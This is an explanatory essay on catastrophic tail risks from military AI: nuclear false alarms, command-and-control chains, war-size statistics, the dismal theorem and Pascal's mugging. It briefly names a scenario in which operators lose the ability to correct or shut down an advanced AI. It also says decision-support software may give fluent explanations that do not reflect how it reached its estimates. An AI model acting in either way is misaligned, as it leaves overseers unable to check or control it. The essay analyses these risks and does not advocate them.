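# Tail risks from military AI and their role in political decisions

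## What is a tail risk, and what does AI do in armed forces today?

A tail risk is an unlikely outcome that would cause very large damage. Armed forces that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) face several such risks. The one with the longest record is unintended nuclear war. Its best-known near miss was a false alarm in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983.

Shortly after midnight that day, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow where officers checked warnings from new satellites that watched the American missile fields for the heat of a launch. The Soviet Union had connected the satellites to its strategic command system only that year. An alarm sounded for one missile, then for four more. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep natural light out of the sensors, but Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*,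 suspect that sunlight caused the alarms. Near the autumn equinox the satellite, the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana and the sun lined up, and high clouds over the field probably reflected sunlight into the sensors.

Petrov judged the alarm false and reported this to the command center above him. His main reason was that he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the satellites, and that ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing.

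*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives reasons for caution about the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Soviet planners had rejected launch on warning, the policy of firing on warning data alone. If the General Staff had accepted the alarm, the leaders would have held a conference call and could then have issued a "preliminary command", which switched on the circuits for a launch order without giving one. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Several people and steps therefore stood between Petrov's screen and a missile launch. However, relations with the United States were very bad that autumn, and the record of Soviet procedures has large gaps.

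So the chance that this alarm would end in war was probably small, but nobody can say how small. To compare such a danger with ordinary ones, analysts use the expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. In an invented example, a nuclear war would kill 100 million people and has a one in 1,000 chance of starting in a given year. The expected loss is then 100,000 deaths a year, the same as for a danger that kills 100,000 people every year. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss falls to 10,000 deaths a year, so the result depends on a probability that is hard to estimate.

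A war that began this way would be an example of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict widens through error or misreading and no side intended it to. Some specialists use the word "inadvertent" more narrowly. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses it for cases where a state acts on purpose but does not foresee that it will cross a rival's threshold. The paper calls escalation accidental when it follows from a mistaken or unauthorized act. The broader definition includes both kinds.

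American warning systems produced false alarms too:

- **1960.** On 5 October a radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising Moon, and NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command, received a signal of a massive Soviet attack with a stated certainty of 99.9 percent. According to Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, some accounts describe calm checking and others something close to panic.
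- **1979.** On 9 November software that simulated a Soviet attack, meant for testing NORAD's computers, got into the live warning display. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, includes the NORAD commander's later admission that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.
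- **1980.** On 3 June a faulty chip worth 46 cents apparently put stray 2s into messages that should have read zero, and screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed 2 incoming missiles and then 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The fault came back on 6 June, and the crews started their engines again.

### From the sensor to the launch order

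Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit the order. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes how US doctrine divides this work into force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. A single alarm is simpler to follow as a sequence of events, from sensors through assessment, advice and decision to transmission. AI could be used at every step, with different consequences at each.

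Early warning starts with satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket plume, and radars, which then track the missile. A ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between continents, and Wright estimates that a US president would have perhaps 10 of those minutes to decide how to respond. Machine learning could help to distinguish a launch from a sunlit cloud, or search imagery for mobile launchers. Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI belongs in early warning and will greatly improve it, and that only the decision to use nuclear weapons must be kept from AI. The Moon echoes of 1960 are still a reason for caution, because nobody had thought of that problem before the radar went into service, so nobody would have included it in a training set.

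Officers must then assess whether the signal means an attack. Most of this is routine. In 1979 and 1980 the American command centers held 1,500 to 2,000 conference calls a year about possible launches, and judged fewer than 100 a year to be potential threats to North America. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs minute by minute how badly the routine could work. On 3 June a display showed the duty officers the false numbers, while direct data from some of the satellites and radars showed no attack. NORAD gave an all-clear three minutes after the first reading. The officers still kept to their checklists, moved up to a more senior conference 24 minutes into the alarm, and closed it only at 32 minutes. Three days later, Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft although everybody knew that the system was generating errors.

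People were in charge throughout, so the episode met the usual standard of a human in the loop, which requires a person to take or approve a decision before anyone carries it out. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, warned President Carter that a different malfunction might cause another false alert, but held that the people reading the data would prevent any irreversible step. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less sure. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the same officers might have gone further than starting engines if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment or a political crisis had been under way.

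An AI system at the assessment link would replace the row of numbers with a finished picture of the situation. That could worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In 1980 an officer who doubted the screen could telephone NORAD. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* points out that with an AI system, such a call may not resolve the doubt if the people at NORAD also do not know how the software arrived at its picture.

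A decision-support system is software that advises a human decision-maker by analyzing information or proposing options. The SIPRI paper distinguishes programs that organize data, programs that predict what will happen next and programs that recommend a course of action. A staff officer might use one to estimate how an adversary will respond to a strike, and the estimate might reach the president in a briefing that doesn't identify it as the software's output.

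A head of state or a small group of leaders makes the decision, and this is the step where governments have most readily promised to keep a human in control. In the last step, transmission, orders and codes go to the crews of silos, submarines and bombers. AI has a more modest use here, helping to defend the networks against intruders.

A real command system is more complicated than a chain of five links. According to Shanahan, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and far more ordinary military sensors and networks feed into them or could. So even if a state keeps AI out of every nuclear system it owns, AI can still shape what its leaders believe about an attack, and they might not know it.

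### Who acts, and what survives

Decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons, though public debate often confuses the two. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that flies to an area, finds a radar by itself and destroys it is an autonomous weapon. If a program ranks a hundred buildings as likely command posts and an officer orders strikes on ten of them, the program is decision support, however little time the officer spends on each building. The danger with decision support is that people may judge the program's recommendations poorly, whereas with an autonomous weapon no one reviews the choice of target before the strike.

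Some systems are hard to place in these categories. According to the SIPRI paper, Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. The word "autonomous" alone does not make clear whether the Russian navy intends Poseidon only to steer itself across an ocean or also to choose what to destroy.

Whether any of this makes nuclear war more likely depends heavily on how many nuclear weapons each side thinks would survive an attack. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. States protect it by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them on trucks or burying them in hardened silos. Even a small surviving share can be enough to retaliate. One Soviet document cited by Podvig assumed that about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack and could still destroy 80 targets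 in the United States.

A government with that kind of assurance can wait out a doubtful alarm, as Soviet procedure required. This is central to strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first or to build up quickly. AI can affect strategic stability even when it has no role in launch decisions. If better AI analysis of sensor data let one side find the other's submarines or mobile missiles, the other side would have less reason to wait.

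### Perimeter

The best-known attempt to automate part of the chain is Perimeter, a Soviet system that many writers call the Dead Hand. The evidence suggests it is less automatic than those writers claim when they describe it as able to start a nuclear war on its own. Soviet planners feared a decapitating strike, one that would kill the leadership and cut the lines to the missile crews before anyone could order retaliation, so they built rockets to carry the order. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, describes how these command rockets would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and codes. Missiles in silos could then fire without any action by their local crews.

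Sending up the command rockets was another matter. If the leadership fell silent, a reserve command post could act on its own authority, but only under certain conditions:

- the post had lost contact with the leadership;
- detectors had registered nuclear explosions on Soviet territory;
- the supreme commander had given permission beforehand.

An early plan went further and would have had the system, once activated, launch the rockets by itself unless someone stopped it within a set time. The Soviet authorities rejected that plan, which the chapter connects with a worry that the procedure might be impossible to stop once it was running. The idea came up again in the 1980s, when the proposal was that Moscow would switch on the automatic mode during a crisis and tell its adversary that it had done so. Podvig reports, from Soviet documents, that this proposal found too little support among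 the leaders and that the command system never operated in this mode.

The National Security Archive's term for Perimeter, "semi-automatic", is therefore about right. Machines confirmed the conditions and relayed the order, while the authority to launch passed to a few officers in a bunker. How much discretion those officers had is still unknown. Perimeter shows how fear of a strike that kills its leaders can push a government to delegate and automate in advance, but it is a poor precedent for a computer that decides on nuclear war.

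### What is in use in 2026

Armed forces now use AI mostly for office work, intelligence and planning. In 2026, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp revisited their two-year-old article on AI and nuclear stability for War on the Rocks, an online defense publication. They found that nuclear applications were "clearly taking a back seat" in the US Department of Defense, which was putting its effort into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office functions. American forces had used AI in the war with Iran, mainly to support intelligence analysis and planning. Scharre and Depp gave the cybersecurity of command networks as an example of nuclear work that had continued.

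This fits what Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, wrote in September 2025. He knew of no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use, but he thought AI was almost certain to enter neighboring systems. It is already hard to separate the two. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making, but that humans would keep the authority.

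Ukraine has also used drones with some onboard AI to attack parts of Russia's nuclear deterrent during a conventional war. The SIPRI paper records these conventional attacks, which targeted strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar.

Evidence about the other nuclear-armed states is much thinner. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that how the American and Chinese militaries integrate AI is a well-kept secret. Outsiders cannot even be certain who must authorize a Chinese nuclear launch; the SIPRI paper says only that a collective body may have to approve it.

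Russia's procedures are almost as obscure. The SIPRI paper lists it among the states where one leader decides alone, whereas Podvig considers it almost certain that the Soviet general secretary could not decide alone. He expects today's Russian system to resemble the Soviet one in its basic operations, but he infers this from geography and force structure. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has allowed nuclear use when Russia receives reliable data about a missile launch. This may describe a real launch-on-warning option, or it may be meant to keep an attacker guessing. The doctrine gives no indication of whether AI helps to judge which data are reliable.

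Britain, France, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are also investing in military AI, but the public record does not show what part it plays in their warning and command systems. Shanahan's statement that there is no evidence of direct integration carries some weight for the United States, where generals testify in public and retired officials talk. If a state discloses almost nothing, outsiders would find no evidence whether or not it had integrated AI directly into these systems.

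### Three tails that the debate often mixes

Accidental or inadvertent nuclear war is one of three catastrophes that people have in mind when they warn about military AI. The second is a rival gaining a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on other states. In that case the AI works as intended, and the harm to other states comes from the rival's control of it. The third is loss of control over advanced AI, where a state builds or fields a system that its own operators can no longer correct or shut down. The damage could spread beyond the enemy's territory, and it need not involve nuclear weapons.

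The false alarms of 1960 to 1983 are evidence about accidental war, but we can learn very little from them about how likely a decisive advantage is or whether engineers could lose control of a future system. Remedies for false alarms also do little for these other risks. The year after Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union apparently stationed a warning satellite over the eastern Atlantic to view the American missile fields from a second angle, so that no single reflection could look like a launch from both angles. This was a sensible remedy for false alarms, but it would not address a rival's lead in AI or a system that its operators could not control.

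Some remedies conflict with each other. A government lowers the risk of an accident if it tests AI for years before using it in its command systems. But if its officials believe a rival will not wait, they may conclude that the delay raises the risk of falling decisively behind. An official who speaks of "the catastrophic risk of AI" without saying which catastrophe can use the phrase to defend either waiting or moving quickly.

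## Why do strategists give unlikely catastrophes so much weight?

The simplest reason is that expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by its death toll, so even an unlikely catastrophe can have a high expected toll. Suppose a war that would kill a billion people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting in any given year. The expected loss is a million deaths a year. A policy that halved that chance would save 500,000 expected lives a year, although in almost every year the war would not start with or without the policy.

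A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a billion deaths is arguably worse than a million deaths every year, even though the expected loss, an average over possible futures, is the same. A world that loses a million people a year still has its hospitals, farms and governments. A billion deaths at once would destroy many of the things the survivors need to recover. The expected loss leaves this out because it counts each death the same, however many other people die with it.

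Multiplying probability by harm also helps to rank the dangers of military AI. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people in several regions within a few years. They think autonomous weapons are unlikely to do that in the near term, given their cost and the number states can produce. They see much more potential for catastrophe in the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons. This is why writers on tail risk spend so much time on nuclear command and control, although armed forces mostly use AI for other things.

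### How small yearly risks add up

Even if the chance of a war in any one year is only 1 in 1,000, the chance over many years is higher. If the yearly probability of a war is p, the chance of avoiding one for a year is 1 − p. The chance of avoiding one for n years is (1 − p)^n, provided that p stays the same and one year's outcome does not affect the next. The chance of at least one war in n years is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

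| Yearly probability | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.2% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |

The same yearly risk therefore adds up to much less over a politician's term than over a child's lifetime. If the risk is 1 percent a year, an official who serves for four years has a 96 percent chance of leaving office without seeing the war, while a child who lives another 50 years has only about a 60 percent chance of never seeing it.

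The real risk varies from year to year. It was probably much higher in the autumn of 1983 than in a quiet year. The formula can account for this by multiplying together each year's chance of survival. If 45 quiet years carry a risk of 0.1 percent each and five crisis years carry 2 percent each, the total risk over the 50 years is about 13.6 percent, and most of it comes from the crisis years. A government that wants to lower the total therefore has good reason to examine how its systems behave in a crisis, even if they work perfectly the rest of the time.

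### When nobody gets a second try

Engineers make most technologies safer by studying failures. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and the manufacturer changes the design. This works because one crash leaves the rest of the world intact. Nobody could learn this way from an event that killed everyone, or from one that left people permanently unable to correct their mistakes.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, call a catastrophe "existential" if humanity could not recover from it. They argue that people should look for what could go wrong with AI before it happens, because it may be too late to act if they wait for more advanced systems. Their historical example is a Soviet submarine during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American ships were dropping small depth charges to force it to the surface, and the crew, who had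 no radio contact, did not know whether war had begun. According to the paper, the captain and the political officer had agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla commander, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it.

Petrov's case shows that stories about one man saving the world deserve some suspicion. In this account, though, far fewer people and steps stood between the decision and the weapon than in Petrov's bunker. Nobody knows whether a general war would have followed.

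Strictly speaking, irreversibility applies only to human extinction and a few other outcomes, such as a permanent loss of control over advanced AI. Many possible nuclear wars would leave survivors, who could change their procedures afterwards. The argument from irreversibility is weaker for those wars but still serious, because hundreds of millions of people might die before the procedures changed.

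Near misses let militaries learn without suffering a catastrophe. American commands learned about software tests and faulty chips from the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. But near misses provide much less evidence about how often a false alarm would lead to a launch, because so far none has. Years without a war also provide little evidence about how likely one is. Suppose analysts start out thinking that the yearly probability of war is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1 percent. After 50 years of peace, the standard rule for updating beliefs (Bayes' rule) lowers the probability of the higher figure from 50 percent to 39 percent. Those 50 years would barely help them choose between two estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

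### The sizes of wars

The calculations so far have treated the catastrophe as a single event of known size, but wars vary in size, and the distribution of their sizes gives another reason to worry about the largest. The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson studied the wars between 1820 and 1945 and concluded that their sizes followed a power law, which means that the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^−α. The exponent α determines how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger.

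A power law is one kind of fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme events are rare but far more common than under a bell curve, so that a few of them cause most of the total harm. Adult heights roughly follow a bell curve, and nobody in an ordinary crowd is ten times as tall as anybody else. According to the computer scientist Aaron Clauset, if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average, about 180 million of them would be 17 centimeters tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone who measured people at random would see a long run of tiny ones and might conclude that giants did not exist.

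Clauset tested Richardson's idea with modern statistics in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and restated the results in a chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). His data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, ranging from 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, he estimated an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07.

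When α describes the probability of each exact size, the number of wars of size x or larger falls as x^−(α − 1), here x^−0.53. Wars with at least a million battle deaths are therefore only about 3.4 times rarer than wars with at least 100,000 (10^0.53 ≈ 3.4), and wars with at least ten million are 3.4 times rarer again. Other estimates of α for whole wars run from about 1.5 to 1.7, depending on the period and the types of war, according to *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019). At 1.7, a tenfold increase in size makes wars five times rarer.

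With these exponents, wars that are ten times deadlier are only 3.4 times rarer, so each tenfold band of sizes contributes about three times as many deaths as the band below it. If the bands went on forever, the theoretical mean would be infinite, as it is whenever α is 2 or less. In practice, the average size of past wars is a poor guide to the future, because one new war could be larger than all the earlier ones combined.

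Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb reached the same conclusion with a much longer record. Their paper *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) covers 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 deaths, including civil wars and some mass killings by dictators. Their main estimate is about 1.5, like Clauset's, but the match is partly a coincidence because they report a "shape parameter", whose inverse (about 0.67) corresponds to Clauset's 0.53. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives a range of 0.4 to 0.7 for this quantity, which includes both estimates. Any value below 1 makes the theoretical mean infinite.

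Because a war cannot kill more people than are alive, Cirillo and Taleb cap the number of deaths at 7.2 billion, the world's population in 2015. They use a logarithm to stretch the scale of deaths so that this limit moves out to infinity, fit a fat-tailed curve to the stretched data, and convert the result back to real deaths. The resulting average, which they call the "shadow mean", includes possible wars larger than any so far, up to the limit.

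The limit on deaths makes the shadow mean finite, but it is still high enough for the tail to matter. Cirillo and Taleb scaled past conflicts up to today's population and looked at those with more than 145,000 deaths. The recorded average was 17.7 million deaths, and the shadow mean was 36.9 million, about twice as many. With other thresholds, the shadow mean was between 1.9 and 2.9 times the recorded average.

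If Clauset's law held for wars of up to one billion battle deaths, and no war could be larger, wars larger than the Second World War would account for about 86 percent of all expected battle deaths in wars above his threshold. Raising the limit to eight billion would multiply the expected toll of a war by about 2.7. No war larger than the Second World War has ever happened, so the limit cannot be estimated from historical data.

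#### How far to trust the curve

Only 51 wars lie above Clauset's threshold, and very few of those are large. Other fat-tailed curves fit the same data about as well as a power law, and some of them give the biggest wars a much lower probability. The danger of extrapolating too far is clearest in Clauset's forecast for a war with a billion battle deaths, about 60 times as many as in the Second World War. Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* gives his median waiting time as 1,339 years, with a very wide range. The forecast assumes that whatever made past wars grow would still do so at a scale nobody has seen, with weapons that did not exist for most of the record.

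Clauset's model also assumes that wars start at a constant average rate. On that assumption, the chance of at least one war as large as the Second World War is 43 percent in a century, or about 5.5 percent in a decade. Many people think these estimates are too high because there have been so few large wars since 1945. Clauset tested this objection by simulating many histories under an unchanging process, and 62 percent of them included a stretch at least as peaceful as the period from 1940 to 2003. He calculated that the postwar pattern would have to last about another century to be statistically significant evidence of change.

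Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel dispute this in *After the Hemoclysm* and think that conventional war probably has declined since 1950. They object mainly to Clauset's data set, which for the years before 1914 includes only wars between states that Britain or France recognized. It lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa from 1816 to 1913. These omissions make the nineteenth century look too peaceful and hide a later decline. Using another data set with 252 conventional wars, they find that the rate at which wars began fell sharply after 1950.

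Their criticism of the data is convincing and weakens the claim that the risk of a large war has not changed, but it weakens the claim about fat tails much less. If wars break out half as often, a war of any given size becomes half as likely, but a war that breaks out can still grow very large. The psychologist Steven Pinker, known for arguing that violence has declined, accepts this too. Spagat and colleagues quote his remark that extreme values under a power law are "extremely unlikely but not astronomically unlikely".

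### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman took the worry about tails to its limit. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that for some catastrophes the expected loss may have no finite value at all, even when the probabilities are small. This result became known as the dismal theorem. Weitzman wrote about global warming, but the argument works for any danger with two features: nobody can put a firm limit on the damage, and there is little experience from which to estimate the odds. It goes in four steps:

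1. Analysts must estimate the range of outcomes from limited data. Even if the outcomes really follow a bell curve, the analysts do not know how wide it is, so they have to average over many possible widths. The averaged curve has fatter tails than a bell curve, and more data make the tails thinner without ever removing the problem.
2. A given loss hurts more when people have less. Economists often express this by giving consumption c a value, or utility, of c^(1 − η)/(1 − η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is greater than 1, utility falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero.
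3. To find the expected utility, analysts multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Further out in the tail, the probabilities get smaller but the harm gets larger. If the harm grows fast enough, the sum never settles on a finite number.
4. A society that followed this calculation would give up almost everything it had for a slight reduction in the risk. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares finite costs with finite benefits, no longer gives a usable answer.

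Weitzman avoided an infinite price by capping the harm with a number similar to the value that economists place on a statistical life, but for the end of civilization or of the natural world as we know it. The price then depends heavily on that number, which is probably very large and which nobody knows how to measure.

William Nordhaus, another leading climate economist, agreed that the choice of distribution matters. But in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he held that the theorem's conditions are too limited to cover a wide range of uncertain situations. His draft *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) sets out a simplified version. In it, the probability of consumption c behaves like c^k near zero, where a small k means a fat tail. Multiplying by the utility gives a term that behaves like c^(k + 1 − η), and the total is finite only if k + 2 − η is greater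 than zero. With k = 1.5 and η = 2.5, k + 2 − η equals 1 and the expected utility is finite. With k = 1 and η = 3.5, it equals −0.5 and the expected utility is minus infinity. A fat tail therefore produces an infinite expected loss only if the tail is very fat or the aversion to risk is very strong.

Nordhaus also objected to letting utility fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. If an asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion, Weitzman's formula implies that people should pay, however small the probability of impact. No society behaves like this, and Nordhaus saw no good reason why one should. He preferred to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

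This objection is persuasive, and for war deaths it is almost unavoidable, since they can't exceed the number of people alive. Nordhaus's reply still allows tail risks to matter a good deal. He distinguished "strong tail dominance", where the best policy keeps changing however far into the tail analysts look, from "weak tail dominance", where the best policy eventually stops changing but the tail still has a large effect on it. War looks like a case of weak tail dominance. The expected death toll is finite, but as the calculation with Clauset's exponent shows, raising the limit from one billion deaths to eight billion more than doubles the expected toll.

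Nordhaus also argues, more usefully for military AI, that a tail risk should influence a decision only to the extent that the decision changes that risk. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect policy, however terrible they are. Likewise, the enormous harm of a nuclear war supports a particular rule on AI only if the rule makes such a war less likely or less deadly. An advocate who multiplies a billion deaths by the whole probability of nuclear war has calculated the benefit of eliminating the danger entirely, but a rule that removes one of many possible causes would bring only a fraction of that benefit.

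### Pascal's mugger

Nordhaus's asteroid is an example of what philosophers call fanaticism. A decision rule is fanatical if it lets a tiny probability of a vast harm or benefit outweigh every ordinary concern. "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), a short dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, illustrates the problem. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying. But he makes decisions by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, so the mugger only has to raise the promised reward until handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

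The trick works because anyone can add ten zeros to an imagined reward or disaster without its estimated probability shrinking in step. Nobody can say with any confidence whether the chance that a stranger has magical powers is one in a trillion or one in a trillion trillion. In an invented example, a disaster that would prevent 10^24 future lives and has a probability of one in 10^15 has an expected loss of a billion lives. In that calculation it matters as much as the certain death of a billion people now, even though both inputs are made up. A government that reasoned this way could never finish setting its priorities, because someone could always describe a larger disaster.

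Nordhaus proposes limiting how bad any outcome can count as being, which would keep unlikely catastrophes from dominating a decision. But beyond a certain point, more deaths would then make hardly any difference. Another solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but this lets people ignore a serious risk by dividing it into small pieces. If a military makes 1,000 separate changes to its command system and each adds a one in a million chance of disaster, every change may fall below the threshold while the total reaches 0.1 percent.

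How much of this applies to nuclear war depends on the size of the probabilities. Published estimates vary a great deal, but a yearly risk between 0.1 and 1 percent would mean roughly 1 to 10 percent per decade. People take such probabilities seriously in ordinary life. In Nordhaus's example of a building code, planners prepare for an earthquake that has at least a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and this is not considered fanatical. The possible harm does not have to be astronomical either, because a war that kills 100 million people, as in the earlier example, gives a large expected loss even without counting future generations.

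The evidence that nuclear war could happen is also stronger than the evidence in Pascal's mugging, where Pascal has only the mugger's word that the reward exists. There are arsenals that could kill hundreds of millions of people, and there are records of false alarms. These are reasons to think that the probability is not vanishingly small, and they do not depend on how bad the outcome would be. The charge of fanaticism therefore mostly fails for nuclear war in general.

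The objection has more force against some claims about AI. Suppose someone argues that a new rule on decision-support systems would lower the yearly probability of a billion deaths by one in a million. The expected benefit is 1,000 lives a year, which could justify a considerable expense. But nobody can measure such a small change in the risk of nuclear war, and an opponent could claim with equal confidence that the rule would raise the risk by the same amount. The probability of nuclear war may be far from tiny, but any estimate of how much a particular AI system adds to it is still a guess.

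Loss of control over advanced AI is harder to classify. Some people think its probability is several percent or more, and if they are right, the argument for taking it seriously requires no more fanaticism than the argument about nuclear war. Others think the chance is so small that it matters only if we include countless future lives, in which case the comparison with the mugger is fair. Both groups can agree that extinction would be the worst possible outcome. They disagree mainly about the probability, and imagining a larger loss doesn't resolve that disagreement.

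## How could military AI lead to a catastrophe?

Nuclear weapons can already kill hundreds of millions of people, so AI could contribute to a catastrophe just by making their use more likely. People might order a launch because AI has misled them, rushed them or made them fear that their own weapons could be destroyed. Researchers worry less about software ordering a launch itself, and Maas and colleagues found few signs that any state seriously wants to allow this.

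### False warnings

Whether an alarm is real depends partly on how good the detector is and partly on how likely an attack was in the first place. Imagine an AI system that checks satellite data for missile launches. It catches 99 percent of real attacks, and when there is no attack it raises a false alarm once in 100,000 assessments. To work out whether an alarm is real, officers also need the prior, which is the probability of an attack before the alarm sounded. If the prior is p, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real as

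0.99p / (0.99p + 0.00001 × (1 − p)).

In calm times, the prior probability of an attack might be 1 in 10 million. Ten million assessments would include about one real attack and 100 false alarms, so an alarm would have only about a 1 percent chance of being real. In a grave crisis, the prior probability might be 1 in 1,000. A million assessments would include 1,000 attacks, of which the same detector would catch 990, and about 10 false alarms, so an alarm would have about a 99 percent chance of being real.

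If the system makes one assessment every ten minutes, the calm prior amounts to a 0.5 percent chance of attack per year, and officers would see a false alarm about every two years. The crisis prior is much more extreme than it looks, because it amounts to a 13 percent chance of attack per day.

Leaders can reasonably take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, but nobody can measure the prior probability of an attack, and a frightened government may set it far too high. Suppose leaders believe it is 1 in 1,000, but the adversary has no plans to attack and the right figure is 1 in a million. They would be 99 percent sure that the alarm was real, when the correct probability was about 9 percent. Petrov's alarm in 1983 came during a similarly tense period.

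The detector's error rates are uncertain too. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train a warning system on simulated data. They would also have to rely largely on simulations to estimate its reliability. A crisis could produce conditions that the simulations left out, with launchers leaving their bases and bombers on alert. If the false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000 in those conditions, even the alarm in the grave crisis would be only about 50 percent likely to be real.

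An enemy or a third party could also deliberately feed the system false signals. Maas and colleagues use the term "catalytic escalation" for a nuclear war between two states that a third party sets off by interfering with their command systems.

Armed forces guard against false alarms by comparing different sensors, such as satellites and ground radars. If each of two sensors raises a false alarm once in 1,000 assessments and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together only once in a million. But if the same AI software processes the data from both, a fault in that software could make both report an attack. If this happens once in 10,000 assessments, joint false alarms become about 100 times as common.

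Better sensors would hardly help. If engineers made each one ten times more reliable, independent errors would coincide only once in 100 million assessments, but the software would still cause a joint false alarm once in 10,000. Officers who did not know about the shared fault would also trust a double alarm far too much. If the prior probability of an attack were 1 in 1,000 and the original sensors each caught 99 percent of attacks, they would calculate a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that the double alarm was false, when the true chance would be about 1 in 11.

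Two separate programs could have the same weakness if their developers trained them on the same simulated attacks. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, treats this kind of dependence as one of three factors that determine how dangerous a use of AI is, along with the role of humans and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. During the American false alarm of June 1980, officers could see that direct data from some sensors contradicted their display. If one program had prepared both the data and the display, the officers would have had no independent data to check the display against.

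### Advice that nobody can check

A person who must approve a decision should provide an independent check. This fails if everything the person knows comes from the software they are supposed to be checking. SIPRI therefore sees the main danger of decision-support systems as the possibility that the people who remain in the process may no longer have what they need to exercise judgment.

Suppose a program used by a president's staff estimates an 80 percent chance that an adversary will strike within a day. A human analyst who made that estimate could tell the staff which reports it was based on and whether those sources had been wrong before. A machine-learning system may give them only a fluent explanation that does not match how it produced the number.

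SIPRI considers AI well suited to problems that follow physical laws, such as where a missile will land, and much less suited to inferring what an adversary intends. In a nuclear crisis, the adversary's intentions matter most. Yet a screen can show both kinds of prediction in the same format and with the same apparent precision, even though predictions of intent deserve less trust. The wording can also push a reader towards one conclusion, since "preparations for attack" and "unexplained movement of launchers" could describe the same satellite image.

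Automation bias makes this worse, and armed forces had trouble with it long before today's AI. An officer who has seen a program give good advice a thousand times has little reason to expect the next recommendation to be bad. In 2003, American Patriot air-defense batteries fired on friendly aircraft, which Horowitz attributes to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. Still, software may well be right when an officer is wrong, and humans were in the loop for some of the worst decisions in military history.

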